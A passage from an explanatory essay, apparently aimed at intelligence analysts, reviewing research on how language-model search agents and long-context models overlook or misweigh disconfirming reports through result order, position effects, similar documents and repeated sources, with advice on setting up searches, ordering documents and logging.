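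The instruction affected other models differently. GLM-5 became 30 points more accurate although it opened disconfirming documents in barely any more runs, so the instruction must have changed how the model used them. MiniMax opened them more often and became 10.5 points less accurate. A milder instruction, to open at least one source for each candidate answer, raised accuracy by 16.5 points for Luna and 21 for Sol, barely changed it for Qwen3-Next, and lowered it by 12.5 for MiniMax. Xiao and Yu describe these trials as exploratory and ran them on only six models. An analyst who wants to use such an instruction should first try it on her own model with questions whose answers she knows.

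*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models test hypotheses, gives some idea of why such instructions might work. It adapts a classic psychology experiment in which the player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and has to discover the rule they follow. The player proposes other sets of three and learns whether each fits. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" and tries only sets like 8, 10, 12 or 20, 22, 24 will hear "yes" every time, and may never learn that the rule is any three increasing numbers. Trying 1, 2, 3 would reveal the mistake.

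All eleven models that Jhaveri and colleagues tested made more proposals that fitted their current guess than proposals that contradicted it. For every ten that fitted, they made about one to seven that contradicted the guess, and models that made more contradicting proposals generally discovered the rule more often. Telling the models to think in opposites, or to work out one rule for the sets that fit and another for those that don't, raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 percent among models that reason at length before answering, but had mixed results among the others. Most of the models tested were at least a generation older than those in the wrong-guess experiment, so the exact rates may not hold for newer models.

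Looking for cases that fit a guess can be a useful way to test it. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge an older objection that if the true rule is narrower than the guess, a case that fits the guess can get a "no" and refute it. In document search, this would be like looking for signs that the fleet is loading fuel and finding none. But similarity search always returns something, and an agent that gets 20 loosely related passages may not recognize that its prediction failed. Queries for contrary evidence therefore matter more in a file search than in the number game.

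### First results and dead ends

Two other experiments by Xiao and Yu concern the agent's own history. The first produced the order effect already mentioned. The first page of results always had one document supporting the right answer, one supporting the wrong answer and one neutral document, and the agents had only three tool calls. Agents adopted the wrong answer more often when the document supporting it came first. The increase ranged from 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5 to 66 for MiniMax. The result for a tenth model, Fable 5, was uncertain because some responses were missing.

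When Xiao and Yu instead put all the evidence into the prompt in full, the order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. The exception was Qwen3-Next, which showed an effect of 7.5 points. This suggests that order matters more to an agent that has to choose which documents to open, but the two conditions also differed in how much text the agent saw and what it had to do to see it. The test also used only five tiny documents, so it doesn't address position effects within a long input, which are a separate problem.

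The order of search results can mislead even a strong model like Opus 5. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer in 43 percent of the runs where it didn't open the right document, and in none of the runs where it did.

The second experiment started some agents with a record of ten searches along an unproductive line, and others with an equally long record of neutral searches. Eight of nine models were less likely to switch to a productive line of search after the unproductive record than after the neutral one. For seven of them the drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points, but Qwen3-Next switched in only 23.5 percent of runs after the unproductive record, compared with 87 percent after the neutral one. Describing the earlier searches as someone else's made no detectable difference. An analyst who wants a fresh look at a question should probably start a new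 session without the notes from the old one.

Agents on the open web may behave differently. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) asked two agents to compare Microsoft and Alphabet, with special attention to growth, to resilience, or to neither. The priority detectably changed the search wording of the agent built on Claude Sonnet 5, but not that of the agent built on an OpenAI model. The wrong-guess experiment would lead us to expect roughly the reverse. However, a priority is different from a hypothesis, and with six runs per condition they could easily have missed a modest effect. At the very least, a search habit measured in one setting is weak evidence about how the same company's models search in another.

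### Comparing what the agent opened with the whole file

All of these experiments depend on knowing the right answer in advance, which nobody does for a real question. But it may be possible to estimate whether the documents an agent opened are representative of the file. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this, Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*.

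In CESS, every document has a score between −1 and +1, depending on which way it points and how strongly. The target is the average score of all the documents available for the question, which the study calls the candidate pool. The agent's report in effect reflects the average score of only the documents it opened. The difference between the two averages is the kind of error that Meng's identity describes.

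To estimate the pool average from the opened documents, the software has to record how likely the agent was to select each one. A document the agent was unlikely to open gets more weight, because it represents similar documents the agent didn't open. The calculation has three steps.

1. Before the search, predict a score for every document from features such as its title, and take the average of these predictions.
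2. For each document the agent opens, subtract the predicted score from the actual one. Divide the result by the number of documents in the pool, by the probability of selecting that document, and by the probability that the search would get as far as that round.
3. Add up these results, divide by the maximum number of rounds, and add the average from step 1.

Suppose a pool has five confirming documents, each scoring +1, and five disconfirming ones, each scoring −1, so the true average is 0. The agent always makes four selections. In each round it has a 16 percent chance of picking any given confirming document and a 4 percent chance of picking any given disconfirming one, and it may pick the same document more than once. For simplicity, let every predicted score be 0.

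A confirming document then contributes 1 / (10 × 0.16) = 0.625, and a disconfirming one contributes −1 / (10 × 0.04) = −2.5. If the agent opens three confirming documents and one disconfirming one, their uncorrected average is +0.5, which looks like fairly strong support. The corrected estimate is (3 × 0.625 − 2.5) / 4, or about −0.16, which is much closer to the truth.

| Documents opened (confirming, disconfirming) | Chance of this result | Average of opened documents | Corrected estimate | After shrinking |
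|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 41% | +1.00 | +0.63 | +0.34 |
| 3, 1 | 41% | +0.50 | −0.16 | −0.09 |
| 2, 2 | 15% | 0.00 | −0.94 | −0.52 |

Over many runs, the corrected estimate averages exactly 0, while the opened documents average +0.6. But single runs vary widely. In the third row, the agent happened to open a balanced set, and the correction made the estimate much worse. CESS therefore shrinks the correction, keeping only part of it and otherwise relying on the predictions. The last column shows the estimate with 55 percent of the correction kept, close to the figures used in the main test. Shrinking looks especially good here because the predictions happen to have the right average.

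That main test used 200 questions from medical systematic reviews, with 3,169 studies between them. Two fairly small open models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, searched for four rounds each. They were tested with the studies in their original order, with supporting studies first, and with opposing studies first. Compared with averaging the opened documents, CESS reduced the mean error by 9.2 percent, from 0.174 to 0.158, and the gap between the supporting-first and opposing-first estimates by 39.4 percent. Without shrinking, the correction did slightly worse than no correction.

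The gains were larger with a publicly available research agent on 36 debate topics, where the error fell by 60 percent, from 0.573 to 0.229. Most of that improvement came from the predicted scores, since averaging them without using the opened documents gave an error of 0.240. In a longer test on the same kind of topics, a cruder method beat CESS, with an error of 0.243 against 0.310. It moved the average of the opened documents three-quarters of the way toward the typical average for other questions. I think these results are good evidence that the opened documents are often unrepresentative, but weaker evidence for CESS as a way to correct for that.

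CESS can't show how the search affected what the agent read. Suppose an agent searches the same file twice, once with supporting documents ranked first and once with opposing documents first, and the documents it opens average +0.6 and −0.4 respectively. The ranking has shifted the opened average by a full point. If the correction works, both estimates move toward the same pool average and the difference disappears. A reviewer who compared the corrected figures would conclude that the ranking had made no difference. Xiao and colleagues prove that the same limitation applies to any method that recovers the pool average however the search was run.

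Measuring a search policy's effect requires changing the policy and rerunning the search. Xiao and colleagues did this in 4,800 runs, varying whether the agent or a random draw chose the documents and whether the agent or a fixed limit ended the search. The differences between corrected estimates correlated only weakly with the measured effect of letting the agent choose the documents (rank correlations of 0.24 and 0.27 for the two models).

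The correction also requires every document to have some chance of being selected. An ordinary agent that picks from the first page of results gives most of the file no chance. The method can then give only a range, and if 90 percent of the documents could not be selected, the range would cover 90 percent of the scale. The pool average also counts every document equally unless the user sets other weights, so by default it does not adjust for reports that share a source.

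### Setting up the search

The person running the search should choose its queries, cut-off, stopping rule and records before seeing any results. Otherwise they can easily keep adjusting these settings until the results look right.

The first query, such as "activity at the main naval base in October", should name the subject, place and period but no expected outcome. The analyst can then list what she would expect to see if the leading conclusion were true and what she would expect if it were false, and search for both. For the fleet, the second list might include ships in dry dock, crews on leave, fuel shortages and a foreign visit to the port. Searching for such events works better than adding "not" to the original question, because a contrary report may contain no negation. The analyst should also run separate queries for alternative spellings and for each language in the file.

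The final selection should include a set number of results from each query. If the software instead merges all the results and keeps the 20 with the highest scores, the confirming reports can fill the list again. If it keeps 20 results from each of five queries, the dry-dock report is ranked only against other reports about ships in port.

The search agent's instructions should probably also leave out the leading conclusion. A user's tentative guess misdirected several models, even though the user had asked them to check it. One session can collect the documents with no mention of the answer the analyst favors, and another can assess them. If the instructions must include the leading conclusion, they should also include every serious alternative, in similar wording.

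The simplest protection against poor ranking is a larger cut-off. Raising it from 20 results to 200 includes every document ranked 21st to 200th, but still misses one that ranked 900th because it shares no vocabulary with the question. The extra text also causes problems when the model has to read it. The analyst can check the cut-off by looking at the results just below it. If they include relevant reports, the cut-off is too low. When the whole file fits comfortably in the context window, the analyst can skip the search and load everything.

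Stopping rules matter because an agent that chooses when to stop may do so as soon as the evidence looks settled. Suppose a large file is evenly split between confirming and disconfirming documents, and the agent opens up to ten at random. If it stops once it has seen two more confirming documents than disconfirming ones, 55 percent of runs end with that lead, while only 32 percent end with disconfirming documents ahead by two or more. If it always opens ten, each side leads by two or more in 38 percent of runs. The average lead over many runs is zero under either rule, because runs that continue can end with disconfirming documents far ahead, but the official usually sees only one run.

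It is uncertain how much real agents do this. When Xiao and colleagues repeated a search on the same question, letting the agent choose documents had a fairly consistent effect, but letting it decide when to stop did not. Even so, a fixed rule adds little work. The analyst might require 12 queries, at least four of them for contrary evidence, and a set number of documents opened from each. It is also reasonable to extend the search while new relevant documents keep turning up, as long as the rule applies regardless of which conclusion the documents support.

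Finally, the system should save every query, the full ranked list of results, the documents the agent opened, in order, and the reason the search ended. Without the ranked lists, a reviewer can't tell whether the search missed a contrary report or the agent saw it in the results and didn't open it. The log should also include the date range, the cut-off and the version of the embedding model, since changing any of them can change the results. If the system adds a little randomness to which documents it opens and records the probability of opening each one, a reviewer can also estimate whether the unopened documents tend to support or contradict the assessment.

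Some agents leave less of a record of what they read. In the runs that Sharma and Suchdev recorded, the agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 never opened a page and wrote its reports from the search results alone. A log of opened documents would have been empty, even though the reports had citations.

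## How position and length affect what a model uses

A report in the context window can still fail to affect the model's answer. One possible reason is a position effect, in which moving a document within the input is enough to change the answer. The length of the input and the number of similar documents around the relevant one can also matter.

### The original experiment

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) made the effect well known with *Lost in the Middle*. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and gave each one to several models along with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The others were the passages that a search tool ranked as most relevant among those without the answer. They then moved the answer passage to different places in the list. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 20 passages.

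| Place of the answer passage | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8 | 59.9 |
| 5th | 57.2 | 55.9 |
| 10th | 53.8 | 56.8 |
| 15th | 55.4 | 57.2 |
| 20th | 63.2 | 60.1 |

With an input of 20 passages, only about 3,000 tokens in total, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo fell 22 points when the answer moved from the first passage to the tenth. It partly recovered toward the end of the list, making a graph of accuracy roughly U-shaped. With no passages at all, the model got 56.1 percent right from memory, slightly better than when the answer was in the middle of the 20 passages. Claude-1.3's accuracy varied by only about 4 points with the answer's position, so models already differed a good deal.

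The curve can also take other shapes. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests for long inputs, extended the experiment to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the answer was near the end, and in long inputs they often did better when it was in the middle than at the start. Putting an important report first is therefore not a dependable way to get a model to use it.

### Why position matters

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. In each layer, the model adds information from other tokens to each token, in proportion to the attention weights. The information in the last token after the final layer determines the next word of the answer.

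Most models use causal masking, so a token can collect information only from itself and earlier tokens. This favors early text, because the first token's content spreads to every later token, and those tokens pass it on again in the next layer. Residual connections, which add new information to old, instead favor recent text because they preserve what the last token already carries.

To see how the two combine, suppose there are three tokens, and each attends equally to itself and every earlier token. The table shows how much each token contributes to the third token's representation.

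| Setup | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, masking only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers, masking only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers, with half of each token's content kept at every layer | 32% | 24% | 44% |

After one layer, the third token is an equal mix of all three tokens, and half of the second token's content comes from the first. At the next layer, the third token averages all three again, so the first token's share of it rises to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3, or 61 percent. If every token keeps half of its content at each layer, the third token's own share recovers and the second token has the smallest share.

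Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, extends this calculation to any number of layers. With masking alone and *H* layers, the influence of a token that stands a fraction *x* of the way through a very long input is

(ln 1/*x*)^(*H* − 1) / (*H* − 1)!

For two layers, this gives an influence of about 3.0 for a token 5 percent of the way in, 0.69 at the halfway point and 0.05 at 95 percent. Residual connections add a spike of influence at the last token. The proof covers an idealized, untrained model with uniform attention and no position encoding, the signal that marks each token's position. In a real but untrained 24-layer model, influence followed the predicted pattern almost perfectly, with or without position encoding. The trained version kept the overall U-shape.

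However, Chowdhury does not claim that influence in this sense measures accuracy, or that training can't overcome the pattern. The spike in influence falls only on the last token, which in a typical prompt is part of the question, not the last document. So the idealized model alone doesn't explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo did better when the answer was in the 20th passage than when it was in the 10th. Training seems to spread the spike backward over nearby text.

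Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) apply a similar calculation to trained models in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, using measurements of how much new information each layer adds. Their proofs assume that a later token never gives a larger share of its attention to the opening stretch of a text than an earlier token does, which was very nearly true in the models they checked. Under that assumption, masking pulls influence further toward the start with every layer, and stronger residual connections pull it toward the end. Position encodings that give nearby tokens more weight also pull it toward the end.

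These pulls often produced a U-shape in the models they studied, but the theory doesn't require one in every model. Across 30 combinations of model and data set, its predictions were much closer to the measured influence than those of an earlier theory that left out residual connections (an average distance of 0.09, compared with 0.62). The newer theory takes the strength of each pull as given and doesn't explain how training produces it.

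*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measured, layer by layer, how much each word matters when four older models predict the next word from only ten words of text. The importance of the most recent words grew from layer to layer, while that of the first words peaked early and then declined. Scrambling the words made almost no difference, so the pattern doesn't depend on meaning. The finding is compatible with the theories, though it looks different at first, because in the later layers the last word's position may already hold information collected from earlier words.

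Training can also change the curve. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), whose later paper also has a title beginning *Lost in the Middle*, trained small models from scratch to recall lists of 64 words. Models trained to give the whole list recalled nearly all of it, while models trained to give only the last few words learned to favor the end. When two versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned both tasks together, their recall of the whole list became U-shaped. A larger Llama model still recalled nearly everything. So an analyst can't work out the size of a position effect from a model's design alone, and a new version of the same model may behave differently.

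### Finding one document among twenty

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues repeated the 20-document experiment with newer models in four languages. They used 500 questions per language and put the answer document in the 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th position. The table shows the percentage-point gap between the best and worst positions for four of the eight models.

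| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (small) | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The gap of 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 in English amounts to about ten questions out of 500. Part of it may be chance, because the best and worst of five scores almost always differ, even for a model with no position effect. Small models had larger gaps. Some large models also had larger gaps in languages other than English, so an analyst with a file in Arabic shouldn't rely on a test in English.

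Li and colleagues also ran two DeepSeek models in reasoning mode, in which a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The models' accuracy then varied less across the five positions, and Li and colleagues call such models nearly immune to position effects.

Comparing 22 points in 2023 with 2 points now probably overstates the progress. The other 19 documents in the newer test were random, which made them easier to dismiss than look-alikes. Large models may also answer some public questions from memory, in which case the document's position wouldn't affect their score. Neither advantage would apply to a file of similar, secret reports. Still, Liu and colleagues found that position mattered even with random passages, so the newer models do seem to be less affected by it.

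### When the task itself is in the middle

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*. They placed a school math problem at the end or in the middle of a long input and filled the rest with solved math problems, unanswered math problems or unrelated prose. The table shows how many percentage points six of their nine models gained or lost when the problem moved from the end to the middle.

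| Model | Solved problems, 8,000 tokens | Solved problems, 64,000 tokens | Unanswered problems, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −12 | −88 | −76 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −8 | −32 | −56 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | +2 | −36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 0 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −2 | −4 | −32 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | +2 | −20 |

Each test had only 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little, but some drops were much larger. MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96 percent of the problems at the end of a 64,000-token input and 8 percent of those in the middle. When the surrounding text was unrelated prose of the same length, it did as well in the middle as at the end. Among the five models that Zhang and colleagues tested first, 76 percent of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22 percent for problems at the end, which suggests that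 these models often answered the wrong problem.

The two studies can both be right. Both tested the same two DeepSeek models, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the contrast. DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of 2.7 points when it had to find an English document, but lost 32 points when its task was surrounded by unanswered problems.

Li and colleagues kept the question at the end and moved only the document that answered it, whereas Zhang and colleagues moved the question itself. Li and colleagues also used unrelated documents as the surrounding text, while the largest drops in the math test came from text that closely resembled the task. With unrelated prose and 8,000 tokens, the first five models in the math test stayed within 4 points of their usual accuracy, which fits the findings of Li and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that interference from similar questions, rather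 than position, may explain part of what they measured.

An analyst who puts her question after the documents avoids the most severe of these failures. When Zhang and colleagues kept the problem in the middle and repeated it at the end, all nine models came within 4 points of the accuracy they had with the problem only at the end, at a length of 8,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, two of the four models they retested still fell 10 to 12 points short. Similar text is harder to avoid, since an intelligence file may contain fifty reports on the same port in the same format.

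### Length and similar documents

Adding documents to an input makes it longer and often adds material that resembles the relevant document. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of length and similarity using 270 questions, each with its answer in one document, typically a report, paper or manual of about 30 pages. Models received that document alone or with two or four others that didn't contain the answer. The added documents were either on a similar topic or on unrelated ones, and both sets were about equally long. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

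| Model | Right document alone | With four unrelated documents | With four similar documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

Adding four unrelated documents roughly tripled the input length and lowered the models' scores by 1.5 to 3.7 points. Adding four similar documents lowered the scores of gpt-5-mini and grok-4.3 by about 6 points each, and that of gemini-3.5-flash by less than 1. Luo and colleagues ran each test only once, so the small differences may be noise, but both 6-point drops were statistically significant. They consider the extra harm from similar documents a tentative result, clearest for gpt-5-mini.

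All three models missed about a quarter of the questions even when they had only the right document. They had more trouble reading one long document correctly than ignoring four others. Some of the errors may come from converting the documents to plain text, since gpt-5-mini scored about 4 points higher when it received page images or the original PDF files. An analyst who loads scanned reports as extracted text may lose more accuracy from the conversion than from a longer input.

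Other models are more sensitive to length. In the math test, Qwen 2.5-7B, an older and smaller model, lost 4 points in the middle of 8,000 tokens of unrelated prose but about 30 points at 32,000 and 64,000. MiMo-v2-Flash's losses among solved problems grew from 12 to 24 to 88 points over the same three lengths. However, losses don't always grow with length, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost more among 8,000 tokens of unanswered problems than among 64,000.

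### Using every relevant document

Almost all of these experiments test whether a model can find one answer in one place, but an intelligence assessment depends on many reports. Suppose a model uses any given document 98 percent of the time. In a test with one answer document, it would score 98 percent. In a file with 30 relevant reports, the chance that it uses all of them is 0.98 to the 30th power, or about 55 percent, if the misses are independent. In the earlier 30-report example, omitting one disconfirming report moved the probability of an attack from 50 to 61 percent. In real files, a missed report matters less when other reports make the same point.

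A question with one answer also makes it clear what to look for. One question in the 2023 experiment was who got the first Nobel Prize in physics. The model only has to find a name, and once it has, the other 19 passages no longer matter. But no single report in the file answers the question "Will the fleet sail this month?" The model has to recognize that a dry-dock schedule, a leave roster and a fuel invoice are all relevant, and then combine them.

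Models find evidence more easily when it repeats the words of the question. In a second test, Liu and colleagues gave models a list of up to 300 pairs of random codes and asked for the partner of one of them. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly with inputs of about 15,000 tokens. But it answered only 56 to 60 percent of ordinary questions correctly when given 20 passages, compared with 76 percent when given only the passage containing the answer. Stating the question both before and after the input made every model nearly perfect on the codes but hardly helped with the passages.

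These models are old, but the result shows why a vendor's claim that a model can find a phrase anywhere in a million tokens isn't very reassuring. The model might still overlook the dry-dock report, which shares few words with the question. NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark that Zhang and colleagues cite, tests long inputs with questions that require more than literal matching.

Some benchmarks require evidence from many parts of the input. RULER includes tasks in which the model has to aggregate information. Counting-Stars requires the model to collect many scattered pieces of evidence, but not to add them up. The word-list experiment of Salvatore and colleagues, a small test of this kind, suggests that models can learn to report every item in an input, at least when they have trained on exactly that task and the input is 64 words long.

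The newest models' results on such tests are hard to find because developers often don't feature them. Zhang and colleagues looked for seven families of long-input benchmarks in what developers published at the release of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1. They found none in the main results tables, which emphasized coding and agent tasks. DeepSeek did report 51.5 on LongBench-V2, a test on long documents, but only for the base version of its model. Buyers who want to know whether a model uses a whole file will probably have to test it themselves.

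### Whether disconfirming documents suffer more

None of these experiments labels documents as confirming or disconfirming, so they cannot show whether models neglect disconfirming ones more. In most of them, one document matters and the rest are distractions. A position effect by itself makes a model neglect documents regardless of whether they support the conclusion. The neglect becomes selective only if a document's place in the file is related to whether it supports the conclusion.

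Similarity between documents could matter more than position, but it isn't clear whether it makes a model more or less likely to notice a contrary report. A single contrary report among 20 confirming ones in the same format is a little like the math problem among similar problems. A model may mistake it for another confirming report, or may notice it because its content differs.

The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues' small analysis of 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. They attribute the difference in 38 percent of these cases to conflicting documents, which the model failed to compare or reconcile when it answered directly. The analysis doesn't show whether the model's direct answers tended to follow the majority of the documents, the first one, or the one that fitted its expectations.

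### Choosing the order, the batches and the reasoning effort

The question should come after the documents. In a long input, it is also worth stating the question at the start, because this adds little text and greatly helped older models find exact matches.

The analyst should choose the order of the documents before she sees any results. Shuffling is a good default because it breaks any link between a report's position and its source or date. Date order makes events easier to follow but puts the oldest reports together at one end. If she uses date order, she should at least repeat the run with the order reversed.

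The order of hypotheses in a prompt can also matter. Li and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions and changed only whether the right answer was A, B, C or D. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 points in English but by 20.8 points in Chinese. An analyst who asks a model to choose between four explanations should therefore run the prompt with the explanations in different orders.

Software can also sort documents by how much attention the model gives them and put those with the most attention last. *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper largely produced by an automated research system, tested this on two models from the Llama 2 generation. One round of sorting raised one model's accuracy from 73 to 95 percent and the other's from 36 to 47 percent. But each question had only one document that contained the answer.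 In an intelligence assessment, the same method would move reports that received little attention further from the end, which could make the model neglect them even more.

It is harder to decide whether to load the whole file or split it into batches. Six hundred reports of 750 words come to about 600,000 tokens, which fits in a million-token window. But the position tests described above stopped at 128,000 tokens or less, so they don't show that a model would use all 600 reports. In a smaller batch, each report sits among fewer similar ones and closer to the question. The model can't compare reports in different batches, though, and it may leave a contrary report out of the summary if that report looks minor within its batch.

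One compromise is to have the model read 20 reports at a time and write a short note on each one, not a summary of the batch. It then receives all the notes together and writes the assessment. At 100 tokens per note, 600 notes come to 60,000 tokens, which is within the range of the tests above. Each note should name the original source, so that the model can recognize repeated claims from different batches. Mixing sources and dates within each batch reduces the risk of losing all the reports of one kind to one bad batch. There is no well-tested batch size, so 20 is only a starting point.

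More reasoning usually helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. Telling DeepSeek-V4 to think step by step cut its gap on English multiple-choice questions from 8.1 to 1.5 points, while the gap for GPT-5.2 stayed at 3.6. In the math test, three of the four newest models had reasoning switched on, and they still lost 20 to 56 points among 8,000 tokens of unanswered problems. Reasoning also takes time and money, which add up over 30 batches. If an analyst can't use it throughout, she should probably save it for the final step, where the model has to compare conflicting reports. She should also use the same setting for every batch so that no report gets a more careful reading than others.

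## Weighing documents that disagree

A model that has read every document in the file can still give a contrary report too little weight. But low weight isn't always a mistake, so a reviewer first needs to know how much weight the report deserves.

### Discounting and neglect

If an agent has no access to the port, his report about it should get a likelihood ratio close to 1. In the earlier formula, discounting lowers a document's weight *w* for a good reason, while neglect lowers its use *u*. Both leave the document with little effect on the judgment, so a reviewer has to examine the reasons to tell them apart. Low weight is a fault only when the stated reasons don't support it.

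A good reason to discount a disconfirming report concerns how the report came about, such as the source's access or past accuracy, and applies equally to confirming reports from similar sources. "It doesn't fit the other reporting" is usually a bad reason, because the odds already include the other reporting, and using it to lower this report's likelihood ratio counts it twice.

Suppose the odds that the fleet will sail this month start at 1 to 1. Five reports all repeat one agent's claim that it will. A single intercept, in which the harbor office sends its tug crews on leave for the month, suggests that it won't. The agent's claim has a likelihood ratio of 2, and the intercept has a likelihood ratio of 1/5.

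| How the model counts the reports | Odds of sailing | Probability | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's claim once, intercept in full | 2 × 1/5 = 0.4 | 29% | unlikely |
| Agent's claim five times, intercept in full | 32 × 1/5 = 6.4 | 86% | very likely |
| Agent's claim five times, intercept ignored | 32 | 97% | almost certain |
| Agent's claim ignored, intercept in full | 1/5 = 0.2 | 17% | very unlikely |
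| Agent's claim once, intercept discounted | 2 × 0.447 = 0.89 | 47% | roughly even chance |

The first row is correct. In the second, the model overcounts a shared source, as in the earlier 30-report example. In the fourth, it makes the opposite mistake and dismisses the agent's claim altogether because it comes from only one source.

Whether the 47 percent in the last row is right depends on the reason for discounting the intercept. If the navy is known to send false messages on this channel, the analyst might give the intercept a reliability rating of 0.5, which changes its ratio from 1/5 to 0.447 under Zlotnick's method. If the model instead discounted the intercept because five reports outnumber one, the 47 percent would be the result of neglect.

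### What the model learned in training

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarizes two studies of how models respond when documents contradict what they learned in training. Xie and others found that models could be very receptive to coherent evidence that contradicted their training, but also favored evidence that agreed with it. In ClashEval, models replaced their own correct answer with a wrong one from a retrieved document more than 60 percent of the time, though less often when the error was implausible.

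*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt a source's error more often when it matches an answer they already found plausible. A test that uses arbitrary wrong values may therefore miss the errors a model is most likely to adopt.

More recently, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed four models short reports from invented news outlets and asked whether claims were true. Some claims were about invented people. Others contradicted facts the models knew, and were either false or updates that were true in the experiment's invented world.

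Given three differently worded reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim about invented people, but only 31 percent of the falsehoods that contradicted known facts and 41 percent of the true updates. The last two rates were 51 and 53 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 25 and 28 percent for phi4, a smaller model. The models' prior knowledge helped them reject false reports, but it also made them reject true updates almost as often.

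If a navy has stayed in port every winter, a model may resist good evidence that this winter is different. This is a serious problem in intelligence work, where reports of change are often the most valuable ones. When the leading conclusion is also the conventional one, a model that resists such evidence will neglect mainly the documents that contradict that conclusion.

### Repeated claims

In the main experiment by Metales and colleagues, the models judged 80 false claims about invented people, so they had little evidence besides the reports. The table gives the percentage of false claims each model accepted.

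| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6 | 71 | 44 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 (14B) | 21 | 90 | 50 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 85 | 100 | 0 |

Llama 3.2 and phi4 treated copies as confirmation, and the note made no significant difference to either. The Gemini models showed no statistically significant increase in acceptance from one report to three copies, though Flash had little room to increase. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same outlet, so it was responding to the number of outlets. A model might likewise treat an agent's claim as confirmed when three agencies each republish it under their own heading.

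Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note. It accepted 64 percent of the claims after a single report but none after three copies with the note, even though three copies provide as much evidence as one. It also rejected all the true claims about invented people. This is the mistake in the fourth row of the fleet example, and it shows that even accurate information about sources can lead a model to neglect evidence.

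None of these prompts included a report against the claim, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would weigh five copies of a report against one intercept that contradicts it. The models are also small or fairly old. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that most of the models it tested heavily discounted exact repetition.

Newer models can weigh shared sources almost perfectly when the prompt describes exactly how the reports are related. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models 2,976 invented cases in which two sources each produced three reports on a yes-or-no question. Each report was right 65 percent of the time, and the prompt stated how strongly errors were correlated among reports from the same source.

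Reports are partially correlated when, for example, three officers question the same agent. The agent may be wrong, and each officer may also misunderstand him. The second and third reports guard against an officer's mistake but not the agent's, so they add less than reports from new agents would. The table shows how many independent reports would carry the same weight as three agreeing reports from one source.

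| Correlation | Correct weight | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but one or two cases. Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreement at every level of correlation. Two older open models did even worse when the reports were fully correlated, treating three reports as worth 3.4 and 5.5 independent ones when the correct value was 1. GPT-6 Luna often repeated the starting probability from the prompt, so it made too little use of the reports.

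Real files don't include the correlations between reports. When Shao and colleagues described the level of dependence only in words, Opus 5.5 matched the exact answer in 32 percent of cases and Sol in 44 percent. They may not have been far off, since a match had to be within 0.001. Opus 5.5, for example, gave three reports a weight of 1.86 when the correct figure was 1.70. Strong models therefore seem able to do the weighting if someone has worked out which reports share a source.

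### Why models follow different cues

Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, suggest one reason models differ so much. When a text gives two values for the same fact, the later value is usually the current one. It also often appears only once, because the old value has had time to be repeated. A model that learned to pick the most recent value and one that learned to pick the rarest would give the same answers on such text.

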